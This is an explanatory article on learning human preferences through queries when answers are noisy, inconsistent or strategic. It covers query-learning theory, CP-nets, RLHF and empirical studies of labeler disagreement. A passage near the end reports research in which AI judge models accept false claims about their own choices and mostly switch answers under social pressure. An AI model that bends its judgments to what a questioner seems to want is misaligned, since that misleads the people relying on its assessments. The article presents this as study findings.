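# Learning human preferences by asking questions when the answers are inconsistent or strategic

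## What does it mean to learn preferences by asking questions?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them. Recommender systems and some auctions do this. AI developers do it on a large scale by asking people which of two chatbot answers is better and training the chatbot on the replies. People's time costs money and their patience is limited, so it matters how few questions are enough. Since the 1980s, computer scientists in computational learning theory have been proving results about how many questions are needed.

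Learning preferences by asking questions involves a teacher, a learner and a target. The teacher is the person or group who answers the questions. In AI oversight, this is a human overseer or a pool of labelers. The learner is the algorithm that chooses the questions and builds a model from the answers. The target is the true preference or rule the learner is trying to recover. In the textbook version, the teacher always knows the right answer and gives it. Real people don't always do this, but research on faulty answers usually starts with a method that works for perfect answers and then examines how it fails when they are imperfect.

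### Two kinds of question

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the standard definitions of membership and equivalence queries. An algorithm has to learn a set of cases within a larger collection by querying a teacher. In a membership query, the algorithm names one case, and the teacher says whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes a complete description of the set. The teacher says yes if the description is exactly right, and otherwise says no and gives a counterexample, which is a case the description gets wrong. The teacher may choose any counterexample, even the least helpful one, and the algorithm must still succeed.

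A preference can easily be represented as a set of cases. Let the cases be ordered pairs of outcomes, and write c(A, B) = 1 if the teacher prefers A to B and 0 otherwise. Then "is A better than B?" is a membership query about the pair (A, B), and results about learning 0/1 functions carry over to preferences. Angluin gives an example of this form, in which the cases are pairs of poker hands and the target is the set of pairs where the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents two hands and asks whether the first one wins. In an equivalence query, the learner might propose that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher could refute that with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks.

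An equivalence query about a person's values would present a full account of which outcomes they prefer to which, then ask whether it is right in every case and, if not, where it goes wrong. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) includes a query of this kind, written out in words, for auctions. The query lists some bundles of goods with a value for each, gives the rule for calculating the value of every other bundle from these, and asks the bidder to check that all the values are right to within a set tolerance. A language model plays the bidder in the paper, and it is unclear whether a human could do this check reliably.

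### How many answers it takes

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. After k such answers there are at most 2^k different records of what the teacher said, so the learner can end up with at most 2^k different models. If the target could be any of N candidates, the learner needs a separate record for each, which means 2^k ≥ N, or k ≥ log2 N. For a million candidates that comes to 20 questions, and no cleverness in choosing them will bring the worst case lower. (An equivalence query gets round this limit, because a counterexample can carry far more than one bit.)

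The limit is only a lower bound, and sometimes the number of questions needed is far higher. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) explains one of Angluin's hard cases with shoes. A buyer looks at n shoes that make up n/2 pairs. Any bundle with a matching pair will please the buyer, and so will one secret bundle made up of a single shoe from every pair. Asking about a bundle that contains a pair teaches the learner nothing, because the answer is always yes. Asking about any other bundle gets a no unless it is the secret one. With forty shoes there are about a million possible secret bundles, so the lower bound is 20 questions, but the expected number is about half a million. A single equivalence query would be enough, because if the learner proposes "any bundle with a matching pair", the only counterexample the teacher can give is the secret bundle.

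### What counts as success

The shoe example takes so many questions partly because it requires exact recovery, meaning the learner's final model must agree with the target on every case.

Approximate recovery allows some mistakes. The usual version is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Gourdeau (2023) describes in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*. Cases are drawn at random from a distribution D, and the error of a model h is the probability that h and the target disagree on a new case from D. The learner must get that error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The ε allows for a model that is slightly off, and the δ allows for an unlucky sample. The error is measured only on cases drawn from D, so a model of someone's values could meet this standard and still be badly wrong about situations that D rarely produces.

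Approximation can also mean estimating a number. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) studies choices between payoffs at different dates, where a single parameter determines the whole preference. Its algorithm gets within ε of that parameter in a number of questions proportional to log(1/ε), so halving the error takes only a fixed number of extra questions.

Another option is to make a good decision without recovering the preference. Blum and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an auctioneer who wants to divide n items between two bidders so that their combined value is as high as possible. The auctioneer can ask a bidder what a given bundle is worth, which is a membership query with a number for an answer. Suppose one bidder is a collector who would pay $100 for the full set and at most $50 for anything less, and the other would pay at most $50 even for the full set. Giving everything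 to the collector then achieves the highest possible combined value, so the auctioneer doesn't need to know exactly what either bidder would pay for each smaller bundle.

Finding the best division can take far fewer questions than learning each bidder's preferences. In one construction, each bidder has a secret bundle and is satisfied by any bundle at least as large, except the secret one itself. With ten items, working out a bidder's secret bundle takes at least 210 questions in the worst case, while finding the best division takes about eight. The auctioneer finds the smallest size that satisfies the first bidder by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, then finds two different bundles of that size that satisfy the first bidder, and asks whether the items left over from one of them would satisfy the second. If they would, that division is optimal. If not, giving the first bidder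 the other bundle and the second bidder the rest is optimal.

Finding a good decision never takes more questions than learning the preferences exactly, because a learner that knows the preferences exactly can work out the decision. But it can take more questions than learning them approximately. Blum and colleagues describe preferences that can be learned approximately with few questions, but for which the number of questions needed to find the best division grows exponentially in the square root of the number of items. This can happen because a model that is right about nearly all bundles may still be wrong about the one that matters for the decision.

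Recent work applies the decision-first view to AI. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers stakeholders who can each veto a deployment. The learner proposes a mixture of options, such as sending 90% of traffic to a strong model and 10% to a safer fallback, and each stakeholder accepts or rejects it. The basic algorithm learns a stakeholder's exact standard only after that stakeholder rejects a proposal, and it ends with either a mixture everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) considers large populations and assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of an answer's features. One comparison per person is enough to pick the option with the highest average utility, but not to learn how widely utilities vary around that average, which a developer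 needs to know to avoid leaving some users very badly off. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

### An overseer and ten attributes

Suppose an overseer judges an AI system's answers and cares about only ten yes/no attributes. These are whether the answer recommends a course of action, carries a warning, cites sources, admits uncertainty, stays short, uses technical terms, works through an example, uses a list, keeps a formal tone, and ends with a question to the user. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of answer and more than half a million pairs to compare.

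Nobody will answer half a million comparisons, so the learner has to assume some structure. Boutilier and colleagues describe one such structure, the conditional preference network or CP-net, in *CP-nets* (2011). A CP-net has a table for each attribute that records which value the teacher prefers, all else being equal. That preference can depend on a few other attributes, called the attribute's parents. Suppose this overseer wants a warning on answers that recommend a course of action, and finds warnings annoying on all the others. Then "recommends action" is the parent of "carries a warning", and the table for warnings has two rows, one for each value of the parent. An attribute with no parent has a table with one row.

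In a tree CP-net, every attribute has at most one parent. If the dependencies also never form a cycle, ten attributes can have at most nine dependencies, because at least one attribute has no parent. It is then simple to find the best kind of answer by choosing the preferred value for each attribute without a parent, then for the attributes that depend on those, and so on. When two answers differ in several attributes, the model ranks one above the other only if a chain of improvements, each changing one attribute, leads from the worse to the better. Some pairs have no such chain in either direction, so the model does not rank them.

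*The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives an algorithm that recovers a tree CP-net exactly using only membership queries. Each query compares two answers that differ in a single attribute, and there are 5,120 such pairs here.

To find out whether the preference about warnings has a parent, the learner first asks two test questions (the pairs in them are its "test sets"). In both, the overseer chooses between a version with a warning and a version without. The other nine attributes are all "no" in the first question and all "yes" in the second. If the overseer makes the same choice both times, the preference has no parent, because changing all nine attributes would have changed the parent's value and therefore the choice. Here the overseer prefers no warning the first time and a warning the second time, so one of the nine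 must be the parent.

The learner finds the parent by binary search. It sets four of the nine candidates to "yes", including "recommends action", leaves the other five at "no", and asks about the warning again. The overseer now wants the warning, so the parent is among the four. Next the learner sets two of those four to "yes", and then one of the two. After three questions, only "recommends action" is left. If the parent had been among the five, the search might have taken a fourth question. The two test answers already supply both rows of the table, so the learner can move on to the next attribute.

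With n yes/no attributes and e dependencies, the bound is 2n + e log2 n questions. For n = 10 and e = 9, this is 20 + 9 × 3.32, or about 50. Rounding every search up to four whole questions gives 56. There are about 2.4 trillion tree CP-nets on ten yes/no attributes, so the log2 N floor is 42 answers, and no other method could do much better.

Nearly all of this saving comes from the assumption that each attribute has at most one parent. A theorem of Alanazi and colleagues implies that, without any limit on parents, the learner may have to ask about all 5,120 pairs. The algorithm also cannot detect when the assumption is false. Suppose the overseer wants a warning when an answer recommends action or admits uncertainty, but not when it does both. The overseer would then reply "no warning" to both test questions, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the overseer never wants one.

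The questions are also tidier than most real ones. Alanazi and colleagues defend single-attribute pairs partly by arguing that people find it easier to choose between two laptops that differ in only one feature than between two that each have something the other lacks. But the learner has to produce such pairs, and Angluin pointed out in 1988 that this could be difficult in some fields, for example if it meant simulating X-rays of tumors with particular features. This is less of an obstacle for written answers, since a language model can write the same answer with and without a warning.

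This algorithm relies on every answer being correct. A wrong answer to a test question makes the learner miss a real parent or search for one that doesn't exist, and a wrong answer during a search leads it to the wrong parent. An overseer who makes mistakes at random on 5% of questions has about an 8% chance of answering fifty correctly.

### Building the mistakes into the model

AI developers usually start from a model in which inconsistent answers are normal. The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a utility u and sets

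P(teacher chooses A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two utilities. When the difference is zero, the teacher is equally likely to pick either outcome. At a difference of 1, the teacher picks the better outcome 73% of the time, and at a difference of 3, 95% of the time. Under this model, then, people make mistakes often when the utilities are close and rarely when they are far apart. The model also lets the learner estimate how much better one outcome is than the other, which a CP-net can't express.

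Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is commonly based on this model. Labelers compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and the developer fits a reward model, a function that scores outputs, to their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly.

In RLHF, the target is less obvious. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect comparisons without recording who made them, so a labeler may contribute as little as one bit of information, and that the standard methods then treat disagreement as noise around a single shared preference. If two labelers want different things, these methods treat the difference as error.

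### Sorting the faults

A teacher can be wrong in many different ways, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. Four distinctions separate most of these cases. The first three appear in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), and the fourth matters once the teacher has a stake in the result.

| Axis | At one end | At the other end |
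|---|---|---|
| Omission or error | The overseer says "I don't know" | The overseer picks the worse answer |
| Independent or persistent | A misclick, which a second try would probably fix | A misunderstanding, which brings the same wrong answer every time |
| Random or chosen by an adversary | Faults land on questions by chance | Faults land on the questions where they do the most damage |
| Mistaken or deliberate | The overseer believes the answer | The overseer knows better and wants to steer the result |

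When an answer is omitted, the learner at least knows which one is missing, but a wrong answer looks just like a correct one. If errors are independent each time a question is asked, the learner can repeat the question enough times that the majority answer will probably be right. If errors are persistent, repeating the question gives the same wrong answer, so the learner has to compare answers to related questions instead, which is how researchers have approached CP-nets with corrupted answers. Persistent errors are also harder in the sense that, as Angluin and colleagues observe, any method that copes with them also works on independent errors, because the learner can store the first answer to each question and never ask it again.

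The adversary on the third axis is a mathematical device, and nobody has to be malicious. A proof against an adversary covers every possible placement of the faults, including any pattern a tired or confused overseer might produce, but the learner can tolerate far fewer faults than if they fell at random. Two of the standard models combine adversarial faults with persistence, which means that a repeated question gets the same answer. A limited oracle gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and a malicious oracle gives wrong answers on a set of questions that the adversary picks.

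A deliberate fault differs from the others because it depends on what the learner will do with the answer. A bidder may lie about a bundle in the hope of a better allocation, as Blum and colleagues point out. Changing how payments work may stop the bidder from lying, but it will not correct a misunderstanding. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) makes incentives part of the learning problem by requiring an algorithm that asks membership queries to give the person answering a reason to tell the truth.

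Systematic errors follow a pattern across many questions, and they can be sincere. Suppose the overseer would, on reflection, want answers to admit uncertainty, but in the moment always picks the one that sounds more confident. Asking again gets the same choice. The learner receives about fifty consistent answers and returns a CP-net with the wrong value for that attribute.

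## How inconsistent are people's answers?

People often give different answers when researchers ask them the same question twice. How often depends mostly on how hard the question is. People almost never change their answer to an easy comparison, but on hard ones they depart from their usual answer roughly 5% to 20% of the time. They also contradict themselves when researchers reword a question or ask for a score instead of a choice, and different people disagree with each other even more often. Some of this disagreement is not error, and asking more questions will remove only part of the error.

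### Asking the same person twice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave the same people the same moral choices up to twenty times over two weeks. Participants, recruited online, chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

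Three of the six repeated choices were designed to be easy, and in the second study people gave their own usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The other three were close calls. In one, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited two years longer and could work more hours afterwards. About 63% of answers favored A. On these close calls, people gave something other than their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

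People wavered more when they gave the two patients similar priority, as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to each person's answers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this pattern, so the result supports the usual way of modeling mistakes in preference learning. Misclicks don't explain the wavering. After each choice in the second study, a window asked participants to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and on the repeated choices they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it either, since the unusual answers took longer on average (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the close calls).

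A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar rates of inconsistency among 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of choosing which patient should get a kidney. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and they were most consistent when nearly all the features favored the same patient.

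The follow-up also gives some evidence that people were changing how they decided, not just wavering. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart in time, whereas independent errors would make neighboring sessions disagree as much as distant ones. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but if people do change their minds, it is unclear which version of the person a learner should learn from. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or working out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices alone can't show which.

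Repeat tests on AI responses are scarcer and smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then made the same comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They stuck with 74% of the responses they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" seems to count as a change. The sample is so small that the true overall figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers thought the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the strong ones in their main experiments.

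The 68% agreement in the chatbot retest isn't directly comparable with the kidney results. The kidney figures compare each answer with the person's most common answer, while the chatbot figure compares two single answers, either of which could be the unusual one. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give mismatched answers about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The chatbot retest found 32%, so its answers were less consistent than the kidney answers, but not hugely so.

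### Changing the form of the question

People can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. In a preference reversal, someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this finding to 1971 work by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic. It matters for AI because some developers ask labelers to score single responses while others ask them to compare two, and the results may not be interchangeable.

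Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people score chatbot responses and compare them. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of responses, with two students assigned to each pair. Each student scored single responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The researchers then inferred preferences from the scores by treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one. These matched the student's stated preference 60% of the time. In 28% of cases, one method gave a tie and the other didn't, and in the remaining 12% the two methods favored opposite responses.

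For comparison, two different students who compared the same pair matched exactly 59% of the time, so a student's own scores predicted that student's choices only slightly better than a classmate's choices did. A measure that corrects for chance agreement shows a somewhat larger difference, 0.50 against 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only about a quarter of the pairs that produced strong disagreement in one form also did so in the other, so the students mostly found different pairs difficult in each form. Dsouza and Kovatchev never repeated a question in the same form, so it's unknown how many of the 12% would have reversed anyway.

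*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports a better-known result, that scores and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Thirteen crowdworkers gave the scores and thirteen others made the comparisons, so the figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary differences between people. It also counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. These cases made up 45% of the 500 pairs, while outright reversals made up only 14%.

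Bansal and colleagues also found that the format can affect which AI system looks better. They built two systems that each generated 64 responses and returned the one a reward model ranked highest. One reward model was trained on scores and the other on comparisons. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system improved on the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained system by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. The difference between those two gains is small enough to be chance, but the comparison-trained system's large advantage had disappeared. A developer who saw only one of these tests could misjudge how much the choice of training data mattered.

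### Asking different people

Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions, so researchers usually measure how much different labelers agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that kept each labeler's answer. In MultiPref, four labelers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five labelers scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs. Labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. A pair counts as disputed if even one labeler dissents, so two labelers picked at random would disagree less often.

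Zhang and colleagues then read a sample of disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. They concluded that most of the disagreements were not mistakes. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, labelers could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. Sometimes the request was vague and the two responses answered different interpretations of it. Errors in the responses, which some labelers might have missed, contributed to disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

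This is good evidence that disagreement is not all noise, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the examples. They didn't ask the labelers for their reasons or test whether the labelers would make the same choices again. Someone who picked the longer answer might consistently prefer longer answers, or might have glanced at it and thought it looked more thorough.

Asking people the same question twice can help show whether they disagree because they are careless or because they have different standards. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, then saw some of the same pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. Individuals gave stable ratings but agreed only modestly with one another (0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement,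 people should also have contradicted themselves. Instead, they seem to have applied consistent personal standards. Judging similarity isn't the same as stating a preference, but preference datasets could easily include the same test. It would also help developers decide what to model. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of labeler disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

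With enough people, the average answer can be very steady even when individuals are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the answers into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates were almost identical, with reliability scores of 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1 in the two conditions tested. This suggests there were enough answers, but it doesn't show that the average is right, because a bias that most people share would appear in both halves.

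### Turning agreement into an error rate

Theorems about learning from faulty answers usually state how many errors a method can tolerate, while datasets usually come with a figure for agreement. A simple model connects the two. Suppose two labelers answer the same yes/no question, there is one right answer, and each labeler independently gets it wrong with probability v. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

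agreement = (1 − v)² + v².

Solving for v, and taking the answer below one half, gives

v = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If two labelers agree 73% of the time, v is about 16%. The same formula works for one person who answers twice, so the 68% agreement in the chatbot retest gives a v of 20%.

Converting agreement rates to error rates is easy to get wrong, because two people with modest error rates disagree often. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with labelers about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot responses. Wu takes this to imply 10–15% noise. Under the simple model, it implies an error rate of 24.5%, and an error rate of 12.5% would have produced 78% agreement. The 50 people in Wu's experiment matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, which would put the error rate at about 33%.

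All of these figures depend on assumptions that often fail, including that there is one right answer. Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 84% of labelers prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. Two labelers picked at random will again agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), so the formula gives an error rate of 16% when the true rate is zero. Given what Zhang and colleagues found about length and style, a good deal of the disagreement in RLHF data probably comes from such differences in preference.

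The model also assumes the same error rate for every question, though the kidney studies found that people are rarely inconsistent on easy choices and often inconsistent on close ones. Labelers who were always right on 46% of questions and guessed on the other 54% would also agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but their average error rate would be 27%. If errors are independent and difficulty varies, 73% agreement is consistent with any average error rate from 16% to 27%.

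The independence assumption can also fail, which is more dangerous. If confident-sounding text persuades both labelers to choose the same wrong answer, the estimated error rate goes down. If all labelers make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly and the formula gives an error rate of zero. We therefore can't conclude from high agreement that labelers are right, especially when the AI system's outputs may have misled them.

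### Is there a preference to measure?

In the simple model, each person has a preference and sometimes misreports it. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research and psychology to argue that this is often false in RLHF. They use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question, and a learner gains nothing from it. The classic evidence for non-attitudes is a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related from one time to another. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A learner can gain some information from it about what the person cares about, but a different wording may lead to a different judgment.

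Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common such answers are in two datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers compared pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

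I would not lean on either number.

Both counts include pairs where different scores would be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, only 65 had both the same prompt and the same response. The PluriHarms count covers just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the PRISM figure was 55%.

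The strictest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. The researchers sorted these by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four cases of misreading or misusing the scale, and one real but unsettled opinion. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and the researchers called this a non-attitude. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem balanced or evasive.

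The researchers sorted the cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the reply, so the sorting can't confirm what the labeler was thinking. A labeler rushing through the task for pay could have given the same scores. The researchers also picked these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

The effect of wording is easier to see in the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. Across these, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs had similar rates of large swings but very different averages:

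| Pair of prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average for first wording | Average for second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 80 | 65 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22% | 48 | 49 |

For the app, individual swings in opposite directions canceled out, so averaging over enough people would remove them. But one wording of the reactor prompt raised the average by 15 points, and asking more people would not remove that shift. It arose possibly because the two reactor prompts aren't quite equivalent, since only one researcher judged that they were.

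In the paper, filtering out inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variation in the person's ratings by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme were about as scattered as their ratings of unrelated prompts. People with ratios below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than people above it, which is why removing the high-ratio group changed so many verdicts.

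But this ratio involves no repeated questions. Someone who firmly believes that some privacy requests are harmless and others are terrible will get a high ratio, even though they might give exactly the same ratings a month later. Giving the maximum to nearly everything in the serious themes produces a low ratio, which could explain part of the link between low ratios and harsher ratings. The appendix describes majorities of only five randomly drawn people. It reports 17 changed verdicts with low-ratio people and 11 with high-ratio people, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. A safer conclusion is that a developer who filters labelers for consistency may unknowingly choose a stricter standard of harm as well.

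### Failing to notice a swapped choice

If people form preferences on the spot, they may not notice when someone replaces one. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and most explained why they had chosen it. Wu ran a version of this with AI responses, in which 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

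The page showed only one response, so participants had to spot the swap from memory, and the 91% is therefore not an error rate for preferences. Their explanations also suggest that many remembered more than they reported. The explanation fitted the response they had actually chosen in 35% of trials and was too vague to fit either response in another 36%. People clearly justified the response they had rejected in only 21%. The experiment does show that asking labelers to explain their choices is a poor way to catch a wrong label, because most will accept whatever choice was recorded.

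AI judges sometimes accept false claims about their own choices. Wu had fifteen language models choose between responses and explain their choice, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could still see their earlier reasoning, which made the false claim easier to spot. When Wu asked only for a choice, without an explanation, four models became significantly more likely to accept the claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

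Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering. The median of the thirteen models with usable results switched 91% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. A judge that switches under pressure makes systematic errors, because its answers lean towards whatever the questioner seems to want.

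Wu then tested how much wrong labels matter by reversing some of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the altered data and measured the average gap between their scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. Yet the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

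Wu sees this as damage that a developer who tracks accuracy would miss. But steady accuracy may mean that the ranking is mostly intact. Random reversals make people look less decisive, so a Bradley–Terry model should learn smaller gaps between responses, but it should still score the better response higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Which labels were wrong mattered more. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original data about 40% of the time, compared with about 20% when the reversed 30% were chosen at random. People also waver most on close pairs, but they probably do less harm than this because their answers are a mix of right and wrong, while Wu made every label on those pairs wrong.

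In a final test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than random choice, because labels reversed half the time carry no information. But its own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

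### Which errors are which?

Whether a study can separate independent, persistent and systematic errors depends on what it compares.

| Comparison | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One person, same question again | Independent errors and changes of mind | Any error the person repeats |
| One person, new wording or format | Effects of wording or format, mixed with independent errors | Errors that appear in every version |
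| Different people, same question | Differences between people | Errors they share, and whether a difference is a mistake |
| Random halves of the pooled answers | Whether the average is stable | Errors that most people share |

The best evidence for independent errors comes from the kidney studies, where people wavered between two answers, mostly on close calls, and asking again gave new information. But their answers also drifted slowly between sessions, which suggests that they sometimes changed their minds. The clearest signs of systematic errors are the shift in the reactor ratings and the AI judges' changes of answer under pressure. The difference in results between scoring and comparing also suggests systematic errors, though it may be partly because different people took part.

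We can't use several of the most quoted figures to tell the types of inconsistency apart. The 63% agreement on HH-RLHF could come from random slips, differing values or both. Dsouza and Kovatchev's reversals combine the effect of format with ordinary wavering, and Bansal and colleagues' figure also includes differences between people. We can't tell from the ratio behind the 18.6% result whether a labeler is erratic or draws fine distinctions.

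Persistent errors are the hardest to find, because a person who repeats an error looks consistent. The similarity ratings show that people can hold to different standards over time, but not that any of those standards is mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one labeler may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If the developer meant only one of these, the labeler who assumed the other meaning could get many questions wrong and still pass every repeat test by answering the same way each time.

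## How many extra questions do random or limited wrong answers cost?

Independent errors are the easiest kind to remove, because the learner can ask each question several times and take the majority answer. The number of extra questions depends far more on how often the teacher answers wrongly than on how many different questions the learner has. A learner that can choose its questions well can use far fewer than voting requires.

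### Asking again and taking the majority

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability v < 1/2, independently of the others. The learner asks each question r times, with r odd to avoid ties, and keeps the majority answer. In query learning, the general method goes back to *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise* (Sakakibara, 1991). *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) gives a convenient recent version.

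The majority is wrong only if more than half of the r answers are wrong, when the expected share is just v. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−r(1 − 2v)²/2). If the algorithm has L different questions, the chance that at least one majority is wrong is at most L times that. Requiring the result to be no more than δ and solving for r gives

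r ≥ 2 ln(L/δ) / (1 − 2v)².

The CP-net algorithm described earlier needs about 50 questions for ten attributes. With δ = 0.05 and an overseer who is wrong 20% of the time, each question must be asked r = 39 times, or 1,950 questions in total. At a 40% error rate, r is 347 and the total is 17,350. The number of different questions affects r much less than the error rate does, because r grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 50 different questions to 5,000 raises r from 39 to 65 when the overseer is wrong 20% of the time.

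Teh and Goldberg's experiments use the accept-or-reject questions about mixtures that Choo and colleagues introduced. For an AI developer with ten versions of a system to mix, 109 exact answers are enough to learn one stakeholder's standard. If a fifth of the answers were wrong at random, the formula would raise the number of questions to 4,687. That may be fine for an automated test that runs overnight, but it is too many for a regulator or a customer to answer.

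### What voting wastes

The formula overstates how many repeats are needed. At v = 0.2 it gives 39, but an exact calculation shows that asking each of the fifty questions 21 times is enough. A learner can save more questions by moving on as soon as either answer leads by five votes. At this value of v, a right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one, so each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by four, and a lead of five gives odds of 1,024 to 1. The learner then asks each question about eight times on average, or roughly 420 questions in all, with the same 95% chance of getting everything right.

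Even this learner asks more questions than it needs to, because it becomes nearly certain of each answer before moving on. In a search, later answers also give evidence about earlier ones, so a learner that keeps track of this evidence can move on while it is still unsure.

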